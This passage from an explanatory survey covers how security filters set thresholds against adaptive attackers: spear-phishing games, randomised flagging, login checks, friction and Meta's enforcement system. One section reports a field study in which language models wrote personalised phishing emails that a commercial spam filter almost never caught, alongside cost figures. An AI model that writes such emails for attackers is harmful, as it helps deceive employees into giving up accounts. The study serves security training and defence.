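1 − the product of (1 − ak) over all employees worth attacking.

The missed-attack rate f does not appear in this formula, so in this model a filter protects an employee only if it is strict enough to make the attack unprofitable. Suppose V is 12, a is 0.3, k is 0.5 and c is 0.9. An email that arrives is worth 1.8 to the attacker on average, so the attacker gives up only if f is 0.5 or less. Cutting f from 0.9 to 0.6 would block more legitimate mail, but the attacker would still attack and would need 1.7 emails on average, instead of 1.1, to get one through. The company should either make the filter strict enough to deter the attacker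 or set it for ordinary malicious mail alone.

Sharing a password also changes whom the company should protect. If five such employees can provide it, the attacker has a 56% chance of getting it. Deterring attacks on one of them reduces this only to 48%, because the other four remain exposed. Once attacks on four are deterred, deterring attacks on the fifth cuts the chance from 15% to zero. If protecting each of these identical employees costs the same, the company should protect either all of them or none. It could also give the password to fewer people, which would not block any mail.

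Zhao and colleagues compared their settings with the 2015 method and with the best single threshold, using random values for the costs and the employees' weaknesses. When there was no chance of a targeted attack, their settings did exactly as well as the 2015 ones. As attacks became more likely, the 2015 settings did worse than theirs. With one credential and a chance of attack above 50%, the 2015 settings also did worse than the best single threshold. The researchers concluded that predicting attackers' behavior correctly may matter more than having personal thresholds.

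The proposed settings performed best in these comparisons, but they were tested against exactly the attacker they were designed for. They still performed best when estimates of the attacker's costs or of the employees' susceptibility were up to 10% wrong. That is a mild test, because a company's estimates for such rare events could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

The result also depends on nobody noticing the failed attempts. A company that spots several blocked emails to the same person can warn that person or block the sender. Each attempt then carries a risk for the attacker, so a moderately strict filter becomes useful again.

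### Several organisations with separate filters

Spear phishers can also choose between organisations, so a firm that tightens its filter may push attacks on to other firms. *Multi-Defender Strategic Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Laszka, Lou and Vorobeychik, 2016) studies recipients who each set a filter in their own interest. When all of them and the attacker choose at the same time, there is always exactly one Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. This equilibrium is also the best outcome for the recipients as a group, which is surprising because one might expect firms that can push attacks on to others to filter too strictly.

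Suppose the accountant and the engineer in the earlier example work for different firms, and the attacker picks the accountant 82% of the time and the engineer 18%. The accountant's firm multiplies its L of 10 by 82%, adds its N of 1 and finds that its best f is 0.54. The same calculation gives the engineer's firm an f of 0.90. Both people are then worth 5.38 to the attacker, who has no reason to change the odds. These are the settings a single company would have chosen for both employees. The settings match because, with the attacker's odds fixed, each firm's filter affects only its own losses.

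The outcome is less stable if the attacker sees the settings before choosing a target. Either firm could then avoid the attack by filtering slightly more strictly than the other, so both have a reason to keep tightening. The 2016 paper treats this as the short-term case and shows that it may have no equilibrium, although any equilibrium is again the best outcome for the group. However, Lou (2019), in *Towards Improving Allocative Efficiency in Games and Markets*, found that separate defenders who each protect several targets often over-protect them, sometimes by a wide margin.

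### Evidence from real mail

Nobody appears to have published a trial of these personal thresholds in a working organisation. The closest test is of a better filter. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) describes a detector, deployed with a large email security company, that classifies messages partly by the networks that send them. Over four and a half months, it found 3–5% more attacks on businesses than the company's existing filters had caught. The paper also found that over a third of the phishing emails studied came from highly reputable networks, including those of Amazon and Microsoft, so a company could not block the senders' networks without losing a lot of legitimate mail.

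There is better evidence that attackers prefer some people to others. *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?* (Simoiu, 2020) examined 1.2 billion attacks on Gmail users. A statistical model showed that the risk varied with users' characteristics, such as where they lived, although the attacks looked indiscriminate at first. According to Google, attackers sent a typical template to only 100 to 1,000 people, over one to three days, which fits the assumption that attackers limit how many similar emails they send. But these were mostly mass attacks, and they don't show whether attackers respond to differences between filters, the behaviour the game depends on.

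### How AI-written phishing changes the inputs

A spear phisher used to need time to research each target and write a convincing email. To test what happens when AI does this work, Czybik and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to about 7,700 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, as part of the university's regular security training. For 3,310 people, software searched the web for the person's email address, and language models used the results to write a short profile and a personal email. Others received a generic email, and a researcher wrote to 100 people by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

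| Type of email | Share of recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| Personal, written by AI | 10.0% |
| Personal, written by a person | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation by AI almost tripled the click rate. That probably overstates the effect, because most people who got a generic email had no public information online and may have differed in other ways from those who got a personalised one. Generic emails also went to about 600 people who did have public information, and the average click rate across their subgroups was about 6%. The click rate for personalised emails was less than twice that.

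Other features of the study could make the danger look too small. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and the researchers used small AI models that run on a single graphics card, although ChatGPT wrote better profiles in a brief trial. Someone who spent a whole day on each target might well do better than the 24% rate for hand-written emails, which the researchers treat as an upper limit for AI. Only 99 of those emails were delivered, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%.

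In the filtering game, the price of an email may matter more than its click rate. Each AI-written email cost about 3 cents, while a hand-written email that takes seven minutes costs $7 if the writer's time is worth $60 an hour. Suppose that access to an account is worth $1,000 to an attacker and that every click gives access. In the model of Zhao and colleagues, a filter would then deter an attacker who writes by hand if it missed no more than 2.9% of the emails. To deter an attacker who uses AI, it could miss no more than 0.03%, and few companies could filter that strictly without blocking too much legitimate mail.

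When personal emails are easy to write, the assumption that attackers write to only a few people also becomes weaker. Sending many emails is less likely to raise an alarm if each one is different, so A can grow. In the example with the accountant and the engineer, the company's lowest possible loss rises from 9.06 to 13.75 if the attacker can target both. The company should then set each filter as if an attack on that person were certain, and it no longer has to worry about diverting the attack to someone else. Personal thresholds also save only 0.20 compared with the best single setting, down from 1.14 when the attacker can target one person.

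Attackers may have been slow to take this step. Columbia Engineering reported in 2025 that Columbia University researchers, working with Barracuda, had found that over half of spam was AI-written. The lead author, Hao, said attackers were mainly using AI to correct typos and grammar, not to change their strategies.

A more basic problem for the game is that a filter may detect few well-written personal emails at any usable threshold. When Czybik and colleagues tested the university's commercial spam filter, which they had to bypass in their experiment to be sure of delivering their emails, it flagged only 1 of 3,949 attacks. The filter might do better against a real campaign, in which many emails could share a sender or link to a known malicious site. Still, both filtering models assume the same trade-off curve for targeted and ordinary attacks, although Zhao and colleagues note that their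 method could use a separate curve for each.

The best settings change if the filter in the example catches targeted emails only a tenth as often as ordinary malicious ones. The earlier settings, 0.54 and 0.90, now lead to a loss of 13.2, because the filter still blocks a fifth of the accountant's legitimate mail but stops only 5% of the targeted emails. The more lenient filters that the company would choose if it ignored targeted attacks lead to a loss of 11.9. A company in this position can do more by limiting the harm that a fooled employee can cause, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login or giving each person access to fewer systems. If it halved the accountant's L to 5 and kept the lenient filters, the attacker would turn to the engineer and the total loss would fall to 7.9.

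## Attackers who disguise their messages, and thresholds drawn at random

In the previous section's filtering games, attackers could choose their targets but not the content of their messages. In practice, attackers also change what they send. A spammer can pad an advertisement with harmless words until it scores below the threshold, and a fraudster can keep each purchase small. These disguises reduce the attacker's earnings, because an advertisement that hides its product sells less and a small theft brings in less money. A defender who knows how much each disguise reduces earnings can try to predict which ones attackers will use.

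### A spammer who adds harmless words

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled a filter and a spammer as two players with costs. They used a naive Bayes filter and the same mailing-list collection as the Athens researchers. In the simplest version, the spammer gains 20 from each spam message that gets through and loses 1 for each added word, so the spammer can add up to 20 words to a message without a net loss. The spammer knows exactly how the filter works and makes the lowest-cost change that will fool it.

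Dalvi and colleagues then built a second filter that accounts for such changes. To judge a message, it adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that one. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter missed when blocking a legitimate message was penalized ten times as heavily as missing a spam message.

| What the spammer does | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the filter that expects disguises |
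|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Adds words at a fixed price each | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words at a price per letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every spam message past the ordinary filter, but the second filter caught as many as the ordinary one had before the spammer adapted. It also blocked no legitimate messages in that test, while the ordinary filter blocked two. The second filter can safely deliver a message that looks like blatant spam, because a spammer would have disguised it.

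That reasoning covers only one round of responses and leaves out every move after it. A spammer who expected the second filter could send the original advertisement unaltered, and the filter would let it through. When Dalvi and colleagues simulated a longer contest, the filter's results kept swinging between two levels. The harmless words that the spammer added became signs of spam, so the spammer stopped using them. They then became signs of legitimate mail again, and the spammer went back to them.

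### Weighing an attack's reward against detection

One way to account for the later moves is to look for a Nash equilibrium between the two sides. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) does this for filters of a fixed mathematical form. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) lets the defender use any rule to decide which users to flag.

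In the game, each user is an attacker with probability b, the base rate. Normal users behave randomly, following a probability distribution that both sides know. An attacker chooses a behaviour that brings a reward r, and loses D if the defender flags them. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus F for each normal user it flags.

The attacker keeps the reward even when caught. This assumption suits late detection, such as when a malicious phone app makes money before the app store removes it. D is then the value of the future attacks that detection prevents. Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption does not suit a spam filter that stops a message before anyone reads it.

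They proved that the defender does no worse by considering only thresholds on the attacker's reward, flagging every behaviour that would earn an attacker more than a certain amount. With ten kinds of behaviour, that cuts the number of possible rules from 1,024 to 11. The cut-offs in earlier sections apply instead to a score for how suspicious an input looks. Attackers can often change that appearance easily, but they can avoid a threshold on the reward only by accepting a smaller reward.

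In most cases the defender should also draw the threshold at random, because attackers could stay just below a fixed one. If the possible rewards in increasing order are r₁, r₂ and so on, the chance of drawing a threshold at rᵢ is

(rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) / D.

Attackers choose the behaviour with reward rᵢ with probability

((1 − b) / b) × λ × nᵢ,

where nᵢ is the share of normal users who behave that way and λ is the cost ratio, F/D. Attackers therefore imitate normal users, but only within the most rewarding part of normal behaviour. The formulas hold inside that range, and the probabilities at its ends adjust so that each set adds up to 1.

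### An example with two levels of activity

Suppose users of a platform show either high activity, which earns an attacker 2, or low activity, which earns an attacker 1. An attacker who is flagged loses 3, and the platform loses 5 for each normal user it flags. Out of every 100 users, 20 are attackers, 8 are normal users with high activity, and 72 are normal users with low activity. Flagging low activity is never worthwhile, because it would flag those 72 normal users.

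According to the formulas, the platform should flag high activity (2 − 1)/3, or one third, of the time. Attackers should choose high activity with probability (0.8/0.2) × (5/3) × 0.1, or two thirds. The table shows the platform's loss per 100 users if attackers know how often it flags high activity and respond in their own interest. The third column is what attackers take, minus the 3 that the platform saves for each attacker it flags.

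| How often the platform flags high activity | Attackers' choice | Net loss to attackers | Cost of wrongful flags | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | High | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| One time in six | High | 30 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| One time in three | Either | 20 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| Two times in three | Low | 20 | 26.7 | 46.7 |
| Always | Low | 20 | 40 | 60 |

If the platform never flags anyone, every attacker chooses high activity and gains 2. If it always flags high activity, the attackers switch to low activity and gain 1 each, so the platform catches nobody and loses 40 by flagging eight normal users. If it flags high activity one time in three, an attacker expects to gain 1 from either choice, and the platform loses 33.3 whatever the attackers do.

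The threshold rule for a single input explains why two thirds of the attackers are highly active. With λ at 5/3, the platform should flag anyone who is more than 62.5% likely to be an attacker. At two thirds, attackers make up 13.3 of the 21.3 highly active users, which is exactly 62.5%. If more attackers were highly active, the platform would flag all highly active users, and the attackers would switch to low activity. If fewer were, it would flag none of these users, and more attackers would switch to high activity.

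A platform that kept applying the threshold rule to last month's data would alternate between flagging and not flagging. While it flags nobody, 20 of the 28 highly active users are attackers (71%), so it starts flagging them. Its loss drops to 20, then jumps to 60 when the attackers switch to low activity. Every highly active user is now legitimate, so the platform stops flagging, and its loss is 20 until the attackers return to high activity and raise it to 40. If these four stages last equally long, the loss averages 35, slightly more than the 33.3 from random flagging. A platform that reacts much faster than its attackers can do better than 33.3, and one that reacts more slowly does worse.

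The best rate of flagging depends on what attackers stand to gain and lose, and hardly at all on the cost of wrongful flags. If that cost rose from 5 to 6, the platform should still flag one time in three, but attackers would choose high activity 80% of the time. The platform should stop flagging altogether only if the cost rose above 7.5.

Dritsoula and colleagues also give an example with 101 levels of activity, in which a normal user accesses a protected target 20 times on average and at most 100 times. Their formulas imply that attackers access it at least 23 times, and that each access beyond 23 adds 1/120 to the chance of being flagged. A user with 100 accesses would therefore still escape 36% of the time. A real company would lose almost nothing by always flagging such a user, since normal users almost never access the target that often.

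In another simulation, the defender began collecting a second signal, the share of a user's attempted connections that fail. The signal helped considerably while attackers were unaware of it, but much of the benefit disappeared once they adapted. A company that judges a new source of data by its first results may therefore pay too much for it.

### How much the company has to know

The game assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs. In the example, the platform does not need to know what attackers want, because flagging high activity one time in three limits its loss to 33.3 whatever they do. But it does need to know how much it loses to attacks. Suppose that catching an attacker prevents a loss of 6 for the platform and causes the attacker a loss of 6, but the platform believes the figure is 3. It should flag high activity one time in six, and would then lose 26.7. Instead, it flags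 one time in three and loses 33.3.

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, relaxed these assumptions. In their model, the defender faces several types of attacker and knows only how likely each type is. Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013) had taken this approach in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* for models that predict a number. Roussillon and Loiseau also let the attacker's reward depend on whether the defender detects the attack. They call the older assumption unreasonable for bank fraud, where a blocked payment may earn the thief nothing. The best defence is still random and still minimises the greatest average loss that attackers can cause. The defender can also learn this defence from labelled examples without knowing in advance how normal users behave.

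Roussillon and Loiseau tested their method only in simulations, one of them based on real card payments. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, provide some further evidence for randomising. They studied people who alter their data to get a favourable decision, and compared the best single decision tree (a model made of yes-or-no questions) with a pair of trees, one of which the company picks at random for each decision. People know both trees but not which one they will face. Someone who can fool only one of them succeeds half the time, and may decide the attempt isn't worth the effort.

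If the company fully optimises its random choice between models, it can never do worse than with the best fixed model, since always picking that model is one of the options. In Geary and Gouk's tests, random choice raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on card-fraud data, 8 on loan data and 15 on house data, depending on how hard it was to cheat. Randomising made no difference when cheating was very hard, because hardly anybody cheated, or when it was very easy, because people could fool both trees. Using more than two trees added little.

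There is little field evidence that attackers behave as the theory predicts. In all these tests, the researchers programmed the attackers to respond as the theory assumes. Attackers on Instagram have adapted to its defences, as the next section describes, but that does not show that they settle into the proportions the game predicts. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that athletes in some sports do mix their moves in equilibrium proportions. But athletes see the result of each move at once, while a fraudster may wait weeks to learn whether an account will survive.

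### Unequal treatment of legitimate users

With random thresholds, a company also treats identical customers differently. The platform in the example flags a third of its highly active normal users, and any reason it gives them would apply equally to the ones it doesn't flag. If it draws a new threshold every week, a normal user who stays highly active has an 80% chance of being flagged within four weeks. Drawing once per account would keep that chance at a third, but would again favour attackers with many accounts.

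Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, argue that fixed thresholds are less fair than random ones. With a fixed threshold, two people with nearly equal scores can get opposite decisions. If the company draws the threshold from a wide enough range, people with similar scores have similar chances. Zuo and Khalili measured unfairness by the largest difference in two people's expected treatment relative to how different the people were. On data based on credit scores, random thresholds cut this measure from 4.4 to 0.1, while the F1 score fell only from 98.6 to 97.5 out of 100. On data about law students, random thresholds cut the measure from 3.2 to 0.6, but the F1 score fell from 68.0 to 58.7.

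Equal chances may not satisfy someone who has lost an account. This objection is strongest where a flag closes an account, and much weaker where it leads only to an extra check. But the alternatives also harm legitimate users. Geary and Gouk note that a fixed model strict enough to deter cheating turns away some deserving people, often those least able to alter their data. In the example, always flagging high activity would affect eight normal users out of every 100 users, compared with an average of 2.7 under the random policy. People would also have to trust that the draw was random, so Geary and Gouk suggest that companies may need outside audits or a source of randomness that anyone can check.

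### Planning for the worst case or the likeliest attacker

Defenders often plan for the most dangerous attacker they can imagine, but this can make a defence too strict for the attackers it meets. Suppose the attackers in the example may be simple scripts that always choose high activity. Against scripts, the platform does best by always flagging high activity, which cuts its loss to 20. If the attackers adapt, the platform loses 60 under the same policy. Flagging one time in three leads to a loss of 33.3 in both cases, so always flagging is better only if the platform is more than two-thirds sure that the attackers are scripts.

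Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, found that overestimating attackers can leave a defender worse off. They simulated ransomware spreading through a network of 50 computers as a stochastic Bayesian game, where chance partly determines what happens next and players lack some information about each other. At each step, the attacker can try to take over another computer, while the defender can scan the network, strengthen computers or restore them to a clean state. Some alerts are false, so the defender can waste effort on healthy computers. The attacker wins by controlling more than 80% of the network.

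Galinkin and colleagues trained two defenders by trial and error. One practised against an attacker who saw only the computers it controlled and their neighbours, and the other against an attacker who saw everything the defender saw. They ran 500 trials against each kind of attacker. Each defender did relatively better against the kind it had trained against, but the one trained against the better-informed attacker did worse on average. It overreacted to false alarms and spent 42% of its actions on restoring computers, the most expensive option, compared with 33% for the other defender. An earlier simulation, *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (2022), had suggested that assuming all-powerful attackers leads to an aggressive defence and more downtime for users.

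The training method caused part of this shortfall. The pessimistic defender lost so often during training that it learned to limit its losses instead of finding ways to win, and longer training made it worse. A company that could calculate the best worst-case defence exactly would avoid this problem, but its defence might still be needlessly strict against weaker attackers.

The random threshold of Dritsoula and colleagues is itself a worst-case plan, because it minimises the greatest loss attackers can cause. It guards against anything attackers might choose to do, but does not overestimate their abilities. In the ransomware simulation, the expensive mistake was overestimating those abilities, so the two results are compatible.

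Geary and Gouk tested whether secrecy helps by hiding a single fixed model from simulated users, who shared the decisions they received. On the card-fraud data, secrecy at first worked at least as well as randomising, but the users had worked out the model within 100 shared decisions, and secrecy then did worse than the random pair. A company whose attackers can make many attempts and compare results should therefore probably assume that they will learn its settings.

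A defender can also revise its assumptions as it goes. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (2024) describes a game in which each side starts with a guess, possibly completely wrong, about how the game works and learns from what it observes. This approach suits frequent attacks, such as card fraud, better than rare ones.

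## Platforms with more choices than block or allow

Most of the filters described so far either stop an input or let it through, but large platforms also have milder options. A website can respond to a suspicious login by asking for a code texted to the user's phone, and a social network can show a CAPTCHA or limit an account to one device. These steps, called friction, slow suspects without shutting them out. (Another option, covered in the next section, is Meta's practice of charging higher prices to advertisers it suspects of scams.) An honest user who meets friction usually loses a little time and carries on, so a platform can check many more suspects than it could block without losing too much business.

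### What a check adds

Suppose honest users of a platform score 30 on average and attackers 60, as in the first bell-curve model. The platform is willing to lose at most 1% of its honest users, and this limit is its enforcement budget. Within that budget, it can block suspects or use a check that stops 80% of attackers and makes 5% of honest users give up.

| Policy | Honest users blocked | Honest users checked | Honest users lost | Attackers stopped |
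|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block above 65 | 1% | none | 1% | 37% |
| Check above 43 | none | 20% | 1% | 70% |
| Check from 44 to 76, block above 76 | 0.1% | 18% | 1% | 72% |

Checking suspects drives away a twentieth as many honest users as blocking them, so the platform can check 20 times as many people for the same lost business. It then stops nearly twice as many attackers as it would by blocking, even though one in five attackers gets past the check. The table counts only the honest users who leave. The gain would be smaller if the platform also counted the time and annoyance of the fifth of honest users who now face an extra step.

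The threshold rule extends easily to a check. Let a missed attack cost 1 and a wrongful block λ, as before. Let c be the cost of the check to an honest user and m the share of attackers who pass it. For an input with a probability p of being malicious, the platform should

- let it through if p < c / (c + 1 − m),
- block it if p > (λ − c) / (λ − c + m),
- check it if p lies in between.

With λ at 9, a platform without a check blocks anything more than 90% likely to be malicious. If it adds the check from the table, so that c is 0.45 and m is 0.2, it should check anything between 36% and 97.7% and block anything above that. This makes the platform stricter between 36% and 90%, where it used to allow everything, and more lenient between 90% and 97.7%, where it used to block everything.

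A check is worth having only if the harm it does to an honest user, as a share of the harm of a wrongful block, is smaller than the share of attackers it stops (c/λ < 1 − m).

These formulas are a special case of a model by Yao, which Derner (2026) applies in *CATWAY* to robots that take instructions in words. The robot can carry out an instruction, refuse it or ask a question. Derner sets penalties of 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, 1 for asking about a clear one and 2 for asking about an unsafe one. If every instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot should act when the instruction is more than 94.7% likely to be clear, refuse when it is less than 40% likely, and otherwise ask. A robot that could not ask would act above 83%. For email, Zhou, Yao and Luo (2014), in *Cost-sensitive three-way email spam filtering*, used penalties to set the limits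 of a third folder for suspected spam, which users check themselves. They reported that the filter then misclassified fewer legitimate messages as spam.

When a rider seemed to be paying with a stolen card, Uber used to decline the ride and sometimes restrict the account. An honest rider then had to contact customer service, which often took a lot of staff time. Now Uber can place two small, random holds on the card and ask the rider to enter the exact amounts. The cardholder can find them in the bank's records, but a thief who has only the card number usually can't. Riders can also switch to another card, and Uber restricts those who fail the check too many times. Uber's description doesn't include figures for how many thieves pass or how many honest riders give up, so an outsider can't tell whether Uber uses the check at the right level of suspicion.

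### What login checks cost honest users

Google has published figures on how its login checks affect attackers and legitimate users. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examines 300,000 checks that Google gave to bots and about 51,000 that it gave to phishers who had stolen the right password. It also examines 300,000 checks given to people who signed in from an unfamiliar device and network but showed no other sign of being attackers.

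| Check | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Probably honest users who did not pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap "Yes" on a phone | 100% | 99% | 62% |
| Enter a texted code | 100% | 96% | 38% |
| Give the recovery email address | 73% | 68% | 34% |
| Give the phone number on file | 100% | 26% | 35% |
| Name the place of the last login | 100% | 10% | 23% |

The questions in the last two rows stopped a smaller share of phishers than of honest users. If failing a check were as bad as being blocked, Google would do better against phishers by blocking people at random. Phishers probably know the answers because their fake login pages ask victims for them. The same questions seem to work against bots, although the two figures for bots come from small samples. A platform therefore needs to know which attackers it faces before it can judge a check. Even texted codes stopped only 76% of attackers who had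 targeted a particular person.

Failing a check usually does much less harm than a block, because the user can try again. Only 48% of users who faced a login check got in during the same session. Within a week 97% had got in, compared with 96% of people who needed only a password, so most honest users were at worst delayed.

The table may make the checks look harsher than they are, since the honest group probably included some hijackers. Google also picks the strongest check that the account's owner should be able to pass, so the rows describe different kinds of users. Still, the delays are a good reason not to check everyone. Stripe's *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026* reports that Roberta Del Monte Radford of Airbnb told a conference that businesses often underestimate the cost of checking everyone.

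### Budgets and weights in Meta's system

Most platforms with many possible responses use hand-written rules to choose among them. YouTube, for example, removes a channel after three strikes in 90 days. Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Response Optimization*, point out that fixed rules don't adapt when attackers learn to get around a response, and that engineers must write new rules for each new response. They describe a system that Meta built to choose responses on Instagram and Facebook.

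The system treats the choice as an optimisation problem. For each account e, it picks an action a, which may be to do nothing. The aim is to

minimise the sum of Abuse(e, a) over all accounts,

while keeping the sum of each kind of Cost(e, a) within its budget B.

Abuse could be the number of spam posts an account makes over the next two weeks. Two separate costs could be the number of legitimate posts lost and the money spent on text messages. The system measures abuse and costs relative to doing nothing, so doing nothing always stays within budget.

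The budgets make this problem hard to solve, because the best action for one account depends on how much of the budget all the others use. Meta therefore replaces each budget with a weight w. With one kind of cost, the system can then consider each account separately and pick the action with the lowest value of

Abuse(e, a) + w × Cost(e, a).

In the spam example, losing one legitimate post is as bad as allowing w spam posts, so w is the cost ratio λ. If the only choices are to block a single post or allow it, blocking is better when p > w/(1 + w), which is the threshold rule again.

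To see how the weight controls the system, suppose it predicts these effects for three accounts over two weeks.

| Account | Spam prevented by a CAPTCHA | Legitimate posts lost to a CAPTCHA | Spam prevented by disabling | Legitimate posts lost to disabling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable spammer | 60 | 0.1 | 100 | 1 |
| Doubtful | 8 | 0.5 | 10 | 6 |
| Probably honest | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 20 |

The next table shows the best actions for three different weights.

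| w | Probable spammer | Doubtful | Probably honest | Spam prevented | Legitimate posts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Disable | Disable | CAPTCHA | 110.2 | 8 |
| 5 | Disable | CAPTCHA | Nothing | 108 | 1.5 |
| 50 | CAPTCHA | Nothing | Nothing | 60 | 0.1 |

If the budget is two legitimate posts, a weight of 0.1 exceeds it and a weight of 50 leaves most of it unused. Any weight between about 0.4 and 16, including 5, is right. With millions of accounts, that range would normally be much narrower, so a company that sets a budget also chooses a cost ratio, perhaps without realising it.

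A budget may be easier to agree on than a cost ratio, but keeping it fixed when attacks surge can make the filter too lenient. In the bell-curve model, a budget that allows the company to wrongly block 0.07% of legitimate messages sets the threshold at a score of 78. That threshold implies a λ of 9 if one message in ten is malicious, and 81 if half are. During such a surge, the company would be treating each wrongful block as nine times worse than before, relative to a missed attack. To keep λ at 9, it would have to lower the threshold to about 61 and raise its budget to 1.8%.

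### How the system predicts and adjusts

Meta's system has a separate predictive model for each combination of an action and a measure, so three actions and two measures would need six models. Each model learns from accounts that received its action, using facts such as the account's age, how often it sends requests and which actions it received before. The models are simple enough for Meta to retrain every day, mostly on recent data.

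The system can learn what an action does only by using it. For each possible action, it draws a random value from the models' range of plausible outcomes, then picks the action with the best draw. This means it sometimes picks an action whose effects are uncertain, which gives the models new data. Like releasing a random share of blocked inputs, collecting data this way has a drawback. Here, some honest users may face a harsher response than necessary.

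Meta takes a random sample of accounts from the day before and simulates what the system would do with slightly different weights. It adopts the weights that lead to the least abuse without exceeding any budget. Changing the weights doesn't require retraining, because the models predict each measure separately and the system applies the weights afterwards. The method assumes that today's users resemble yesterday's. It also ignores the effect of an action on other accounts, such as the benefit to people who no longer see a banned spammer's posts.

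### The experiments of 2023

Wilson and colleagues tested the system against scrapers, bots that copy users' information from a site. They measured abuse by counting scraping requests, giving more weight to those that returned more personal data. To measure harm to honest users, they counted the days each account was active and the days its user reported a bug, since honest users may mistake an enforcement action for a fault.

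The test on each platform used accounts that Meta's classifiers already rated as probably automated, and randomly assigned half to the existing rules and half to the new system. The Instagram test ran for two weeks with about 546,000 accounts in each group. The Facebook test ran for 58 days with about 495,000 in each group, and its results come from the last two weeks.

| Average per account over 14 days | Existing rules | New system | Change |
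|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: weighted scraping requests | 16,700 | 6,830 | −59% |
| Instagram: days active | 2.94 | 2.98 | +1.4% |
| Instagram: days with a bug report | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | +12% (could be chance) |
| Facebook: weighted scraping requests | 3,540 | 3,380 | −4.5% |
| Facebook: days active | 3.26 | 3.25 | −0.4% (could be chance) |
| Facebook: days with a bug report | 0.0012 | 0.0010 | −20% (could be chance) |

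The gain was much larger on Instagram, mainly because the rule that the new system replaced there was cruder. Instagram's rule disabled an account if its automation score was high enough and otherwise did nothing. Facebook's rules also depended on how new the account was and how abusive it seemed, and could send the user through an account recovery process instead of disabling the account. Meta had also put less work into adapting the new system to Facebook.

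The 59% is therefore a comparison with a simple block-or-allow rule. The new system on Instagram could choose among nine actions, including a CAPTCHA, a texted code and doing nothing. No third group received those options under better hand-written rules, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra options and how much from the method of choosing among them. The smaller Facebook result is probably a better guide for a company that already has sensible rules.

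The tests also provide little evidence about users who are only mildly suspicious, for whom friction should be most useful. To protect honest users, Wilson and colleagues limited the experiments to accounts that the classifiers identified with at least 90% precision, so no more than about one in ten was honest. This makes harm to honest users hard to detect. If a tenth of the Facebook accounts were honest and as active as the rest, a 4% fall in the honest users' activity would lower the overall average by only 0.4%. The fall observed in the experiment was about that size and could not be distinguished from chance. Because the measure was active days, stopping a bot can also count as a loss of activity.

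### New costs, new actions and attackers who learn

Meta can add a new kind of cost to the system without rewriting its rules. Texting codes to users costs money, so in September 2023 engineers added a measure of this spending and tested the change on about 1.28 million accounts in each group. Spending on texts fell by 80%, with no significant change in scraping. The system kept texting codes to the accounts where they were most useful and otherwise switched to actions that worked about as well.

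Earlier that year, Meta had noticed signs that the system was too harsh on people who used Instagram through a phone's web browser, so it added a separate cost for lost activity on the mobile website. Wilson and colleagues report a 68% fall in the number of users leaving in their introduction, but a 68% rise in days active, which is a different quantity, in their detailed account. The detailed account is probably more reliable because it includes dates and a significance test. They also report there that scraping fell by 12%. Meta considered the problem too urgent for a controlled experiment and compared one week with another, so something else may have caused part of the change.

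The system can also learn when to use a new action. On Facebook, engineers added one that logs an account out everywhere and then allows it only one device at a time. The system's use of this action fluctuated for about a month before settling, and automated requests then fell by 3%. The system also adapted when a bug in an Instagram identity check left some users unable to finish it. It stopped using the check within two days, without instructions from engineers.

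A warning screen on Instagram told users that their account seemed automated and blocked further requests until they acknowledged it. In a two-week test in March and April 2023, adding the screen to the system's options cut scraping by 15%, and the system used it 13% of the time. A month later, the system used it only 4% of the time. Some abusive accounts had begun to resume their traffic almost as soon as the warning appeared, which suggests that their operators had programmed the bots to dismiss it.

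Scraping still fell by 24% over that month, although this is another comparison over time with no control group. The episode fits the pattern in the previous section, where attackers adapted to a useful new signal and removed much of its benefit. Meta's system limits the damage by switching to other actions, but only after the attackers have adapted.

### Harm that averages hide

The main weakness of enforcement budgets is that they limit total harm but not the harm to any one person. A loss of 1,400 active days uses the same amount of budget whether 1,400 users lose one day each or 100 users lose two weeks each. The same people may also be harmed repeatedly, because whatever made them look suspicious once will often do so again.

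Wilson and colleagues raise this problem themselves, with the example of "power users", honest people who use a platform so heavily that they look like bots. There are so few of them that treating them too harshly has no meaningful effect on the platform-wide figures. If they made up one account in a thousand and were as active as everyone else, shutting them all out would lower average activity by only 0.1%. The Facebook experiment could not reliably detect a fall four times as large.

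A platform can give such a group its own budget, as Meta did for users of Instagram's mobile website. It must first know that the group exists and be able to identify its members, which is hard when their defining trait is that they resemble bots. Small groups also provide less data, so the platform may be slow to notice harm or may react to chance fluctuations. The platform could also cap the harm to each person, for example by having an employee review any account before the system restricts it a second time. That would take staff time, but it would protect people in groups that nobody has thought to measure.

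### Defences that tighten during an attack

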